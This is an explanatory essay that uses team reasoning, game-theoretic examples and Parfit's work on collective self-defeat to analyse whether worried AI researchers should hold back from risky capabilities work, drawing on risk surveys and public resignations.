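# Team reasoning and AI researchers: from "what should I do?" to "what should we do?"

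## The researcher's problem and three games that model it

In team reasoning, a person works out the best combination of actions for all the members of a group, then does her part in it. The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory separately, starting in the 1990s. They wanted to explain choices that look sensible and are common, but that standard game theory (the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide) can neither predict nor justify. Most theories of decision assume that the unit of agency, meaning whoever makes the choice, is a single person, but theories of team reasoning allow it to be a group as well.

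A researcher at a large AI company believes that the field's work carries a real chance of catastrophe. She thinks about leaving, or about refusing to work on the riskier capabilities. But she expects that her employer would give the project to someone else, rival companies would go on as before, and her team would lose one of its more careful members. Her departure would change almost nothing. Every colleague who shares her worry can reason the same way, so they all stay, and the work they fear continues.

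Many AI researchers have such worries. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Other wordings of the question drew similar answers, with a median of 10% for one of them, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. Some people at the leading companies give higher estimates. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the company's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, replied publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Coxon asked those who remained whether they should put their heads down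 because "it's happening anyway". Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a figure of 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Regulation and a coordinated slowdown depend on what companies and governments do together, which no single researcher can do much to change.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put a double-digit probability on AI destroying humanity's future and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He thought the solution in principle was coordinated restraint by everyone. He still took a job at Anthropic, to help design the character of its Claude models. This need not be a contradiction, because whether anyone should build such systems is a separate question from where to work while others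 build them.

### "What should I do?" and "What should we do?"

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, trace the difficulty to the question each person asks separately in standard game theory, "What should I do?", and contrast it with "What should we do?" Parfit (1988) explains the difference in *What We Together Do*, an early draft. Someone who asks what she alone should do treats other people's acts as part of the circumstances, like the weather, whereas those acts are still open if she asks what she and the others should do. The worried researcher takes the choices of thousands of colleagues as given, and each of them does the same.

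The lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?* start from Bacharach's definition of team reasoning, which connects the two questions. Somebody team reasons if she "works out the best possible feasible combination of actions" for everyone in her team and "then does her part in it". "Feasible" rules out combinations that the members could not carry out. Moving from the best combination to her own part requires further conditions, mostly about how the others reason, which the formal versions of the theory spell out.

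Writers on utilitarianism were the first to study the subject. Allan Gibbard (1965), David Hodgson (1967) and Donald Regan (1980) examined how people can each do the most good possible, given what the others do, and still do less good together than they could have. Susan Hurley (1989) argued that people should ask which unit of agency to take part in. Sugden, from 1993, and Bacharach, from 1999, brought the idea into game theory, while Derek Parfit studied conflicts between "each" and "we" within moral philosophy.

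### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In game theory, a game has players who each choose from a list of options. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome achieves what a player wants as an individual. It need not be monetary or selfish, since a researcher's payoff can include her salary, her curiosity and her concern for everyone's survival. A joint plan, which game theorists call a profile, consists of one option for each player.

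The running example uses Gold and Sugden's payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two researchers at different companies each decide whether to hold back from risky capabilities work or carry on with it. The first number in each cell is Researcher 1's payoff, and the second is Researcher 2's.

| | Researcher 2 holds back | Researcher 2 carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Researcher 1 holds back** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
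| **Researcher 1 carries on** | 10, 0 | 6, 6 |

If both hold back, the work slows down, and each gives up something in her career for a safer world (8). If both carry on, they keep their careers and live with the danger (6). If only one carries on, she faces less competition and is among the leaders of the field (10). The one who holds back loses her work and her influence, and the danger remains (0).

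If Researcher 2 holds back, Researcher 1 gets 10 by carrying on and 8 by holding back. If Researcher 2 carries on, Researcher 1 gets 6 by carrying on and 0 by holding back. Carrying on is therefore her dominant option, meaning that it does better for her whatever Researcher 2 does. Researcher 2 reasons the same way, so they end with 6 each when they could have had 8 each. Both carrying on is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a joint plan from which no player can gain by changing only her own choice. Both holding back is not an equilibrium, since either researcher could go from 8 to 10 by defecting. Gold and Sugden's definition also requires mutual cooperation to beat an even chance of 10 or 0, which averages 5. Otherwise the two might do better by taking turns defecting.

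Each researcher can truly say that carrying on is the best action for her, and also that the two of them have a better pair of actions than both carrying on. Gold and Sugden think that arguing between these positions leads to a stand-off, and they look for its source in the unit of agency.

The payoffs are an assumption about what researchers want, and some people close to the industry reject it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2025 that too many of the people involved in AI development want to race for it to be a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone wishes to slow down but feels forced to race. For a player who wants to race, the 8 and the 6 change places, and the table then contains no joint plan that both players prefer to carrying on. We can't tell from surveys about risk which preference people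 have, because a person may put the danger at 5% and still want to go ahead. But in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. So some people in the industry do have the preference behind the 8, at least in a conditional form, though it is unclear how common it is.

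### Hi-Lo

In Hi-Lo the players have no conflict of interest at all. Gold, in *Team Reasoning*, gives these payoffs:

| | Player 2 chooses high | Player 2 chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses high** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *Why thinking as a team is more important than ever*, Papineau (2020) retells Bacharach's football example. One player must pass down the left or the right at the same moment as a teammate starts to run. Both know that the defender on the left is weaker, so obviously they should go left.

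Standard game theory cannot derive this result. High is not a dominant option, because it brings nothing if the other player chooses low. Both choosing high is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both choosing low. With payoffs of 2 and 1, high is the better bet for a player who thinks the chance of the other choosing high is more than one in three. She cannot infer this from the other's rationality alone, since what it is rational for the other to do depends on what the other expects her to do. Bacharach also described a version with £100 for one match and £1 for the other. In that version, a one-in-a-hundred chance that the other player chooses the better option is enough to justify choosing it, but the theory gives no grounds for assuming even that. In experiments, almost everyone chooses high. A team reasoner compares the four joint plans, finds that both choosing high is best for the two of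 them, and so chooses high.

Goodwill turns the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma into a game much like Hi-Lo. Gold and Sugden suppose that each player cares only about the average of the two payoffs. The outcome is then worth 8 to each researcher if both hold back, 6 if both carry on, and 5 if only one holds back. Neither is tempted any longer to carry on while the other holds back. But if both are carrying on, a researcher who holds back alone lowers the average from 6 to 5, so two entirely public-spirited people can both keep carrying on.

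To get out, the researchers need to know about each other's willingness to hold back, and it helps if this is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose a friend tells each researcher, separately, that the other would hold back if she didn't have to do it alone. Neither knows that the other has been told the same about her, so each may still expect the other to play safe and carry on. An open letter that both have signed and read removes that doubt. Employees of Google and OpenAI gave this as a purpose of their 2026 letter on military uses of AI. They said government officials were trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Such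 a letter makes its signatories' stated views common knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee that they will act on them.

### Gibbard's case

The third table uses words instead of numbers, and each entry gives the outcome's value for everyone, not a private payoff. *What We Together Ought to Do* (Dietz, 2016) traces the table to Gibbard's 1965 article. Parfit discusses the same table as Regan's case.

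| | You do A | You do B |
|---|---|---|
| **I do A** | Second-best | Bad |
| **I do B** | Bad | Best |

Dietz adds that the second-best outcome is much worse than the best, and that the bad outcomes are extremely bad. In his example, two industrialists can each release a chemical to reverse global warming. If both release it, it works and does no harm. If neither does, warming kills millions. If only one does, there is too little of the chemical in the air to neutralise its dangerous properties, and the result is far worse than the warming.

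This game has the same pattern of equilibria as Hi-Lo, but a mismatch is much worse. If the payoffs are again 2 and 1 but −100 replaces the zeros, the chance that the other does B must be almost one in two for B to be the better bet, compared with one in three before. The threshold never passes one half, however bad the mismatch, so, as Parfit observes, a person who thinks the other equally likely to do either should still do B. A person with good evidence that the other will do A should do A.

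If both do A, each has done the best she could given what the other did, but together they have missed a much better outcome. The case therefore shows, without assuming that anyone is selfish, that we can judge each person's choice differently from what the pair did together.

Many people in the industry describe their position in similar terms, with holding back as B. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* says that nobody believes they can stop alone, because stopping "hands the frontier to whoever is least worried about it". Similarly, Coxon said that Anthropic's staff think no rival would act as responsibly as they do. That belief may be right, but it is also convenient for people whose salaries and shares depend on carrying on. It is a claim about what rivals would do, which cannot be worked out from the table.

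### From two players to a field

With two players, each player chooses half of the joint plan. Suppose instead that there are 10,000 researchers, and that each receives the average of what she would get by playing the Prisoner's Dilemma above against every one of the others. Carrying on is still dominant, by at least 2 points, and everyone still does better if all hold back (8 points each) than if all carry on (6 points each). In the two-person game, a researcher who switches to holding back raises the other's payoff by 4 or 8 points, but among 10,000 she raises each colleague's payoff by less than a thousandth of a point. The total benefit to her colleagues is still between 4 and 8 points, but none of them would notice their share. Real effects may be less gradual, and perhaps nothing slows down until a whole team or company stops.

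A two-person table also leaves out the people who could replace a player. If a researcher resigns and her employer hires someone equally able, the work goes on as it would have with her.

Researchers also make their choices as employees of competing companies, which have payoffs of their own. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in response to Coxon that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. For an employee, holding back can mean refusing an instruction, and under a joint plan, researchers at rival companies would have to cooperate with people they are paid to compete against.

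Researchers may not agree on which game they are in. In the 2023 survey, half of those who answered put the risk at 5% or less, but the mean estimate was three times the median, which implies that a minority gave very high figures. Two colleagues could therefore fill in the same table with different numbers, whereas Gold and Sugden's basic version of team reasoning requires common knowledge of which joint plan is best. Researchers are better placed than the players in the tables in one respect, because they can talk, publish their views and see what others do before they decide, while the players choose once and without communicating.

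## Parfit on conflicts between each and we

Two researchers who each do what is best for themselves can both end up with less than they could have had. Derek Parfit showed that the same can happen to people who want nothing for themselves. He studied theories of what people ought to do, such as egoism (do whatever is best for yourself), common-sense morality, and consequentialism (do whatever makes the outcome best, counting everyone impartially). The aims people have because they accept a theory T are their "T-given aims". A person successfully follows T when she does the possible act that best achieves her T-given aims.

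In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a theory T "directly collectively self-defeating" when it is certain that, if all the members of some group successfully follow T, each will achieve her T-given aims less well than if none of them had followed it. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, explains that the self-defeat is direct because it comes from doing what T recommends. It would be indirect if it came only from trying to follow T, or from being disposed to. It is collective because the harm to each person's aims comes from everyone's following T. Egoism is directly collectively self-defeating in the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma, where two people who successfully follow it get 6 each and two who fail to follow it get 8 each. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit calls such conflicts each-we dilemmas, in which all achieve their own aims less well than they could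 have together if each does what is best by those aims.

The words "it is certain that" keep cases like the following from counting as self-defeating. Suppose two people with the same aims each choose among three options. The outcome is best if one picks option 2 and the other option 3, second-best if both pick 2, third-best if both pick 1, and bad otherwise. If both pick 1, each has done the best she could given the other's choice, so both have successfully followed consequentialism. If both pick 2, either could have done better by switching to 3, so neither has followed it, yet the outcome is better than if both pick 1. Parfit did not want to call consequentialism self-defeating here, since the two would also have followed it by reaching one of the best outcomes. He made the milder complaint that consequentialism fails to lead them to the best outcomes, though it doesn't lead them away.

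### Parents, patriots and missions

Chappell's *Parfit's Ethics* (2021) quotes a dilemma in which nobody is selfish. Two parents cannot communicate, and each can either give her own child a benefit or enable the other parent to give his child a somewhat larger one. Suppose the smaller benefit is worth 5 and the larger one 8. The first number in each cell is what my child gets, and the second is what yours gets.

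| | You help my child | You help your own child |
|---|---|---|
| **I help your child** | 8, 8 | 0, 13 |
| **I help my own child** | 13, 0 | 5, 5 |

Whatever you do, my child gets 5 more if I help my own. You can reason the same way about yours. If we both act as devoted parents, our children get 5 each, when they could have had 8. The dilemma arises because we have different aims, even though both aims are loving.

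Researchers can be in the same position. Suppose an American and a Chinese researcher each believe they owe it to their own country to keep it ahead. Whatever the other does, each makes their own country more secure by carrying on, but if both carry on, both countries are in more danger than if both had held back. Loyalty to a lab can work in the same way, though loyalty to a mission is less clear. A researcher who wants humanity to survive, and who works at her lab because she thinks it is the most careful, may have exactly the same aim as a rival who thinks the same of his own lab. Evidence could in principle settle their disagreement about which lab is more careful, whereas the American and Chinese researchers could agree about all the facts and still race.

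Parfit thought that an egoist could dismiss these results, because egoism is a theory about what is rational for one person, and no egoist does worse by her own choice. Morality, in his view, has to answer what all of us ought to do, so a moral theory fails if everyone's moral aims are frustrated when everyone follows it. In his 1979 paper, *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, he had already asked whether ordinary morality fails in this way. One remedy is to give up special duties to one's own children and become an impartial consequentialist. Chappell describes a more moderate one. Where common-sense morality is self-defeating, each person should do what best achieves everyone's moral aims, provided that enough others do so too. "Enough" means the smallest number who, by cooperating, achieve the aims of each better than if each had pursued only her own.

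Chappell doubts that cooperation deserves this status, and uses a case from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a human and an alien who wants only paperclips face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate, they save two billion lives and two paperclips. If both defect, they save one billion lives and one paperclip. Whatever the alien does, the human saves a billion fewer lives and two more paperclips by cooperating than by defecting. If the alien's choice really is independent of the human's, defecting seems to be the benevolent thing to do. On this view, cooperation is valuable only for what it achieves. Parfit's revision is therefore most convincing where people think one another's aims are worth achieving, as parents do with other people's children. A researcher who thinks a rival lab's mission is worthless has less reason to accept it.

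### Do shared aims remove the conflict?

Parfit held that a theory which gives everyone the same aims cannot be directly self-defeating. If a group has achieved its common aim as well as possible, no member could have achieved it better by acting differently, which is what it means for each to have followed the theory successfully. So people never have to disobey the theory to reach the best outcome.

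This proves that everyone has followed the theory whenever the outcome is best, but everyone can also follow it and still get a poor outcome. For example, the researchers who cared only about their average payoff could both carry on, because each correctly judges that holding back alone would make things worse.

Hayward, in *Doing Our "Best"?*, describes a larger trap of this kind, the altruist's dilemma. Henry, a new graduate, wants above all to make the world better. An organisation that advises altruists tells him that political reform would do the most good but needs a great many people, who probably won't join. It advises him to take a well-paid job and give to effective charities instead. Henry is persuaded until he notices that his friends, who are as able and altruistic as he is, have received the same advice. By following it, they have deprived reform of the people it needed. They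 all want the same thing, and each has chosen well given what the others are doing.

Parfit thought people could expect one another to aim for the best outcome, at least for two people in Gibbard's case. In his 1988 draft, he appeals to what the economist Thomas Schelling called salience: people who need to meet will go to the place that stands out, and a uniquely best outcome stands out. Hayward replies that this runs into the same circle of expectations as Hi-Lo. Two people can get out of this circle if each treats the other's choice as a coin toss, but treating the others' choices this way makes matters worse for Henry. If reform needs 70 people out of 100 and each of the other 99 tosses a coin, the chance that at least 69 of them join him is below one in 10,000.

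Hayward concludes that people have two sorts of moral reason: team reasons to do their part in the best outcome they could reach together, and act-utilitarian reasons to do whatever is best given what others will predictably do. Neither sort always outweighs the other, because following team reasons turns out well only if enough others follow them too. Hayward advises bringing the two into line by making cooperation a habit, through solidarity and law. Parfit's claim, as he defined it, is little comfort to Henry, but none of this refutes it, because the graduates would also have followed act-utilitarianism if they had all gone into politics.

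In a paper in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, edited by Campbell and Torpman (2024), the philosopher Mark Budolfson goes further and argues that shared aims can be self-defeating in the full sense. In one of his cases, a crowd is stampeding. Everyone would be better off if all stopped at once, but they won't. Anyone who stops alone will be trampled to no one's benefit, so each person ought to keep running.

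In a more exact case, 1,000 people are in isolation booths, and each must choose A or B. If all choose A, each gets 99 units of good. If all choose B, each gets 100. If they split, those who chose A get 10 and those who chose B lose 100,000. Budolfson argues that the danger of B is so conspicuous that everyone can be sure the others will choose A, and must therefore choose A too. Here salience leads people to choose the safe option over the best one. Parfit's own draft contains a similar example, in which rescuers who cannot communicate have two different ways to save ten people and might not all pick the same one, so they should all go for the only outcome that saves nine.

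An impartial person should choose B if she thinks there is more than about one chance in 500 that all 999 others will. If they all do and she chooses A, each of them gets 100,000 less. But a single exception among the others would ruin the plan. If each of them is 99% likely to choose B, independently of the rest, the chance that they all do is about one in 23,000.

Parfit could answer that if everyone chose B, everyone would have followed consequentialism successfully, as in his case of the three options. Budolfson therefore changes the case so that everyone gets 101 if exactly one person chooses A. If all choose B, they get 100 each, but none of them has followed the theory, because each could have improved the outcome by switching. If all choose A, they have all followed the theory, but they get 99 each. Parfit could still answer that everyone also follows the theory in the best outcome,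 where exactly one person chooses A. Budolfson replies that nobody in a booth can know that she should be that person. He argues that a theory has to guide people before they choose, and that, given what they know then, consequentialism directs each of them to choose A.

Whether Parfit or Budolfson is right depends on what it means to follow a theory successfully. Parfit is right that shared aims never require people to miss the best outcome if we judge success by how things turn out, but Budolfson is right that they sometimes do if we judge it by what people know when they choose. Like the people in the booths, a researcher deciding whether to resign must act before she knows what her colleagues will do, although she can ask them and the people in the booths can't ask each other.

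### Parfit's change of mind

*Reasons and Persons* has a chapter on five mistakes in "moral mathematics", one of which is to ignore what people do together. If two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed, neither man's act made things worse for the victim. In 1984, Parfit argued that each still acted wrongly because he belonged to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the death by all acting differently. In the 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit withdraws this explanation, saying that the mistake was his own and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does. On his new view, each gunman acted wrongly because he had reason to believe that his own shot would kill. If the two had agreed beforehand to shoot, each also acted wrongly in agreeing, because that made the other more likely to shoot.

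To defend the new view, Parfit pictures outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. One person can move only along a row or a column of the table, like a rook in chess, while people who change their acts together can also move diagonally, like a queen. He then asks what would happen if only one person acted differently.

| Where the group stands | If one person alone acts differently |
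|---|---|
| On the slope of a cone-shaped mountain, a "Mount Fuji" | The outcome is better |
| In a flat valley | The outcome is the same |
| On a lower peak | The outcome is worse, though a higher peak exists |
| On one of two equally high twin peaks | The outcome is worse, and no higher peak exists |

On the slope, a group falls short of the summit only if some individual could have done better, so it is enough to look at individuals. In a flat valley, such as an election in which too few people vote for the right side, one more vote changes nothing. Parfit still thinks each person should aim for the better outcome, because trying cannot do harm and might succeed if enough others try. This holds only if trying is no burden. If voting is even a slight burden to the voter, an extra futile vote makes the outcome slightly worse, and the valley becomes a lower peak. With twin peaks, the only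 problem is choosing the same one, as when two people win if they both call heads or both call tails.

Gibbard's case is the lower peak. Parfit says that if you and I both do A, each of us acts rightly but we act wrongly. He compares this with strength, since each of us may be weak though we together are strong. He uses "rightly" and "wrongly" in an objective sense, based on what someone ought to do if she knew all the relevant facts, and neither term implies anything about blame. People should act on what they have reason to believe. Suppose ten trapped miners are all in one of two shafts, and each shaft is equally likely. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, closing another does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine in either case. Rescuers should close the third, even though one of the other two is certain to be the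 better choice.

Parfit thinks that, for practical purposes, it is enough to ask what each person should do. In his view, a group's decision consists only of its members' decisions, so calling their joint action wrong assesses the outcome but doesn't guide anyone's decision. Dietz later disputed this position.

### Small effects on many people

Reasoning as a group seems most necessary when each person's effect is tiny. In Parfit's Drops of Water, each of many helpers can add a pint of water to a cart, and the water will be shared equally among many wounded, thirsty men in a desert. Each pint gives each man one extra drop. In the Harmless Torturers, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that makes the pain of a thousand victims imperceptibly worse. As Chappell points out, a torturer who adds a thousandth of full torture to each of a thousand victims inflicts as much pain in total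 as by fully torturing one person. Each torturer therefore does harm, and the wrong does not lie only in what they do together.

Parfit's main argument against relying on the group is that we can't say who belongs to it without looking at individual effects. If the water cart is already full when I add my pint, another pint spills over. I have helped no one, even though I poured just as the others did, so the group that relieved the men's thirst should not include me. We must know whose pints made a difference before we can say who is in the group, and by then we no longer need the group. We also can't measure a person's reason to join by dividing the group's achievement among its members. If five rescuers save 100 people, each may get credit for 20 lives, but if four of them could have saved all 100, the fifth should go and save ten people elsewhere. Parfit left this part of the draft as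 an outline, so he never worked out how it would apply to a group with a membership list or an agreed plan.

He also asks how it could matter whether the water already in the cart came from other helpers or from the rain. If it doesn't matter, the reason to add a pint cannot depend on acting with others.

Parfit sees one use for thinking about what a group does together, which is to make small effects easier to notice, as what the philosopher C. D. Broad called a moral microscope. A driver in Los Angeles who doesn't repair the purifier on his exhaust may feel nothing about the trace of pollution he adds to each person's air. Thinking "we are making these people ill" may move him when calculating his own effect does not. Parfit prefers to use what he calls a Glover pair, after the philosopher Jonathan Glover. For every act whose effects spread over many people, we imagine another act with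 the same total effect on one person. The helper carries her pint into the desert and gives it to one man, and the torturer turns his switch a thousand times on one victim. Parfit thinks the two acts in each pair are equally right or wrong, though someone who can face a single victim may deserve more blame. Later, in *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2004) gave a larger role to thinking about everyone. For thinly spread harms such as pollution and overfishing, he found Kant's test of whether we could will that everyone act this way more successful than the act-utilitarian principle.

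### Where the researcher stands

Parfit's landscape helps the worried researcher say what she means by "it would change almost nothing". If an equally able person would replace her and nobody would be worse off, she is in a flat valley. If her leaving would slow the work a little, she is on a slope. If it would leave the work to less careful people, she is on a lower peak, where leaving by herself does harm. Twin peaks apply only when researchers already agree on the main thing, for instance when they have agreed to pause together and must choose between two equally good dates.

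The answer can also change with the number of people who act. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma among 10,000 researchers, a researcher who holds back when nobody else does loses 6 points and her colleagues gain 4 between them, so the total falls by 2. If everyone else holds back, she loses 2 and they gain 8, so the total rises by 6. The gains and losses balance when a quarter of the others hold back. When everyone carries on, therefore, no researcher can raise the total by holding back alone, even though it would be higher if they all did. Once more than about 2,500 people have held back, each further person who does so raises the total, and the case for doing so needs no appeal to the group.

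Those points count only the effects on the researchers. In a world of about eight billion people, a resignation that lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a billion would save about eight lives on average. The matching case in a Glover-style comparison is a researcher who can save eight particular people by giving up her job. Likewise, a resignation that raised the risk by one in a billion, because someone more careless took over, would kill about eight people on average. So the researcher can decide very little from the small size of her effect, and needs to know whether resigning would raise or lower the risk.

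A researcher on a slope can decide by herself, weighing what she gives up against what others gain, but on a lower peak she needs others to move with her. In another paper in Campbell and Torpman's collection, Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen argue that a willingness to cooperate makes the higher peak the right target only if it actually influences the other person, and that even then the sacrifice may be too great for morality to require it. A researcher may also be on a peak with respect to one act and on a slope with respect to another. Resigning alone might do harm, while telling her colleagues that she would stop if they did requires her to give up much less and makes it more likely that they will move together.

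## How team reasoning reaches a conclusion

Parfit thought it was enough, for practical purposes, to ask what each person should do. Theories of team reasoning start by asking what "we" should do, and then have to explain how the answer gives each member a reason to act. Gold and Sugden therefore write the reasoning as schemas, lists of premises followed by a conclusion.

A logical argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. Gold and Sugden borrow a similar standard from Bacharach, under which a way of reasoning about what to do is valid if it leads only to choices that tend to bring success, as measured by the payoffs. The goal is given in the premises, and the schemas don't determine what anyone should want.

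### Individual, collective and team reasoning

A researcher in the Prisoner's Dilemma who knows that the other will hold back can reason as an individual:

1. I must either hold back or carry on.
2. If I hold back, I will get 8.
3. If I carry on, I will get 10.
4. I want 10 more than I want 8.

So I should carry on.

If she knows that the other will carry on, the numbers become 0 and 6, and the conclusion is the same.

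Collective reasoning has the same form, with "we" in place of "I" and joint plans in place of single acts:

1. We must both hold back, both carry on, or have one of us hold back while the other carries on.
2. If we both hold back, we will get 8 each.
3. If we both carry on, we will get 6 each.
4. If only one of us holds back, she will get 0 and the other will get 10.
5. We want 8 each more than we want any of the other results.

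So we should both hold back.

In *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) see only one ground for accepting the first argument as valid and rejecting the second, which is that the idea of a group agent makes no sense. They answer two versions of this objection. The first is that wanting and choosing are mental states, and only individuals have minds. They reply that both the reasoning and the intention it produces are in an individual's mind, but that she can't reach that intention without referring to the group. The second is that groups aren't the kind of thing that can be an agent. The philosophers Carol Rovane and Philip Pettit believe that some groups are agents, provided they are committed to keeping their judgements and aims consistent. Gold and Sugden don't need to settle this, because two strangers pushing a car can each work out what the two of them should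 do, even if they aren't an agent by Rovane and Pettit's standard.

"We should both hold back" does not yet tell either researcher what to do. Simple team reasoning adds the missing steps:

1. We are the members of group S.
2. Each of us identifies with S.
3. Each of us wants S's objective achieved as fully as possible.
4. Joint plan A achieves it better than any other plan.

So each of us should do her part in A.

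People who identify with a group think of it as a single agent with a single objective, and of themselves as part of it. This is different from liking its members or caring how they fare. Gold and Sugden imagine an open meeting at which someone reads out each premise, everyone present acknowledges it, and someone then reads out the conclusion. The meeting makes it common knowledge that everyone accepts the premises. Someone who reasons alone has no such meeting, so her premises must state that it is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with the group, that every member wants its objective achieved, and that A achieves it best. She can then conclude, "I should do my part in A."

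Individual reasoning is a special case of this schema. If I am the only member of S, identifying with S just means seeing myself as an agent, and the joint plan is my own act. Team reasoning therefore extends standard decision theory without replacing it.

Team reasoning has to get from "we should do X" to "I should do my part in X". Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, quotes Bacharach's argument that logic requires this step: anyone who believes that two people should both keep left as they pass must also believe that each of them should keep left. Gold notes that not everyone accepts this. Gibbard's case shows why. You and I should both do B, but if you are certain to do A, I should not do B. Simple team reasoning avoids the problem through its common-knowledge premises. Whenever they imply that I should do my part, they also imply that you should do yours, and each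 of us can work this out. Gold adds that standard decision theory has a similar gap. A person who resolves tonight to get up at six depends on her later self to do it, and her later self may have other preferences when the alarm rings.

### How both conclusions can be valid

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one valid argument ends with "I should carry on" and another with "We should not both carry on". Each researcher can go through both arguments, but Gold and Sugden argue that this creates no contradiction, because nobody can consistently accept both sets of premises at once. The first set assumes that I am an agent with my own objectives, and the second that we are one agent with ours. Reasoning about how to achieve a goal has to start from somebody's goal, and a person cannot be both a separate agent and part of a larger one within the same piece of reasoning.

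This removes the contradiction but leaves open which argument the researcher should use. She may feel drawn to both, like someone who can't decide which of two things she wants, and reasoning about means to an end cannot settle the choice.

The unit of agency also affects how we should describe what people have done. In one of Gold and Sugden's examples, two people fish the same waters, and each takes so much that the stock is badly depleted the next season. Each does so because taking that much is better for her whatever the other does, so neither intends that "we" deplete the stock. By the same reasoning, if every AI researcher carries on for her own reasons, the field has not decided to race, even though a race results.

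People can also do the same thing for different reasons. Two players of Hi-Lo may both choose high because each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option, which makes high the better choice. Or each may choose high to do her part in the best joint plan. An onlooker could not tell the two cases apart, but Gold and Sugden call the players' intentions collective only in the second.

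### Why best replies do not settle Hi-Lo

Best-reply reasoning means asking which act is best for me, given what I expect others to do. In Hi-Lo, two players each get 2 points if both choose high, 1 point if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. Best-reply reasoning can't tell me which to choose, because my best choice depends on what I expect you to do, and yours depends on what you expect me to do. Both choosing high and both choosing low are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses high with probability one-third and gets two-thirds of a point on average.

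In *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, Gold and Colman (2018) examine several ways out of this circle. A player with no evidence might assume that the other player is equally likely to choose either option, which makes high worth 1 on average and low worth a half. But the other player, if rational, can follow the same argument and will then certainly choose high, which contradicts the assumption. High is still the best reply, but the player's argument for it depended on an assumption she must now give up.

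Hayward pointed out that appealing to salience is circular in the same way. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten simply added a principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone, if there is one. They regarded this as a temporary fix, and Harsanyi later abandoned it.

A team reasoner can choose high without first predicting the other player's choice. She does need it to be common knowledge that both players identify with the pair. That is a strong assumption, but standard game theory also makes a strong one, common knowledge of rationality, and still doesn't tell the players which option to choose. People's choice of high is also easy to explain if they are not perfectly rational. They might think others choose at random, or expect others to think that of them. But Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory to explain such a sensible choice by irrationality.

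### Why altruism is not enough

Perhaps the researchers don't need a new way of reasoning, only better motives. But two researchers who care only about the average of their payoffs can still both carry on, because their game is of the Hi-Lo kind:

| | Researcher 2 holds back | Researcher 2 carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Researcher 1 holds back** | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| **Researcher 1 carries on** | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

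If the other holds back, holding back is better by 3 points. If the other carries on, carrying on is better by 1.

Bacharach used "benefactors" for people who have adopted the team's payoffs but still reason as individuals. Gold reports that Bacharach proved the best team plan is always an equilibrium among benefactors, but that they can also have other equilibria, which are not best for the team. In this table, a benefactor should hold back if she thinks the other is more than 25% likely to hold back. That is a low threshold, but the payoffs give her no grounds for thinking it is met.

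Gold and Colman also consider people who weigh the two payoffs unequally. In Hi-Lo the weights make no difference, since the players always receive the same amount. In the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply depends on how much weight a researcher gives to her own payoff, with the rest going to the other's:

| Weight on her own payoff | Best reply if the other holds back | Best reply if the other carries on |
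|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | Carry on | Carry on |
| Between 40% and 80% | Hold back | Carry on |
| Less than 40% | Hold back | Hold back |

Researchers who care much more about each other than about themselves therefore escape the dilemma. Gold and Colman write that even completely self-sacrificing players cannot solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but their own formula implies that such players can. A researcher who counts only the other's payoff will hold back, because this gives the other 8 instead of 0 if the other also holds back, and 10 instead of 6 if not. Researchers who count everyone equally, as impartial morality requires, give the other's payoff a weight of 50%, and they can still both fail to hold back.

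Other changes of motive have similar limits. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt suggest that people dislike being better or worse off than others. If two researchers feel this strongly enough, neither will want to take 10 while the other gets 0. But both carrying on is still an equilibrium, since they get 6 each and so are equal. In Matthew Rabin's theory, people repay kindness with kindness. This doesn't rule out both players choosing low in Hi-Lo, because when they do, each is already doing the other as much good as she can, given the other's choice. Gold and Sugden conclude that a change of payoffs has to come with a change of agency, in which each player treats the pair as the one who chooses.

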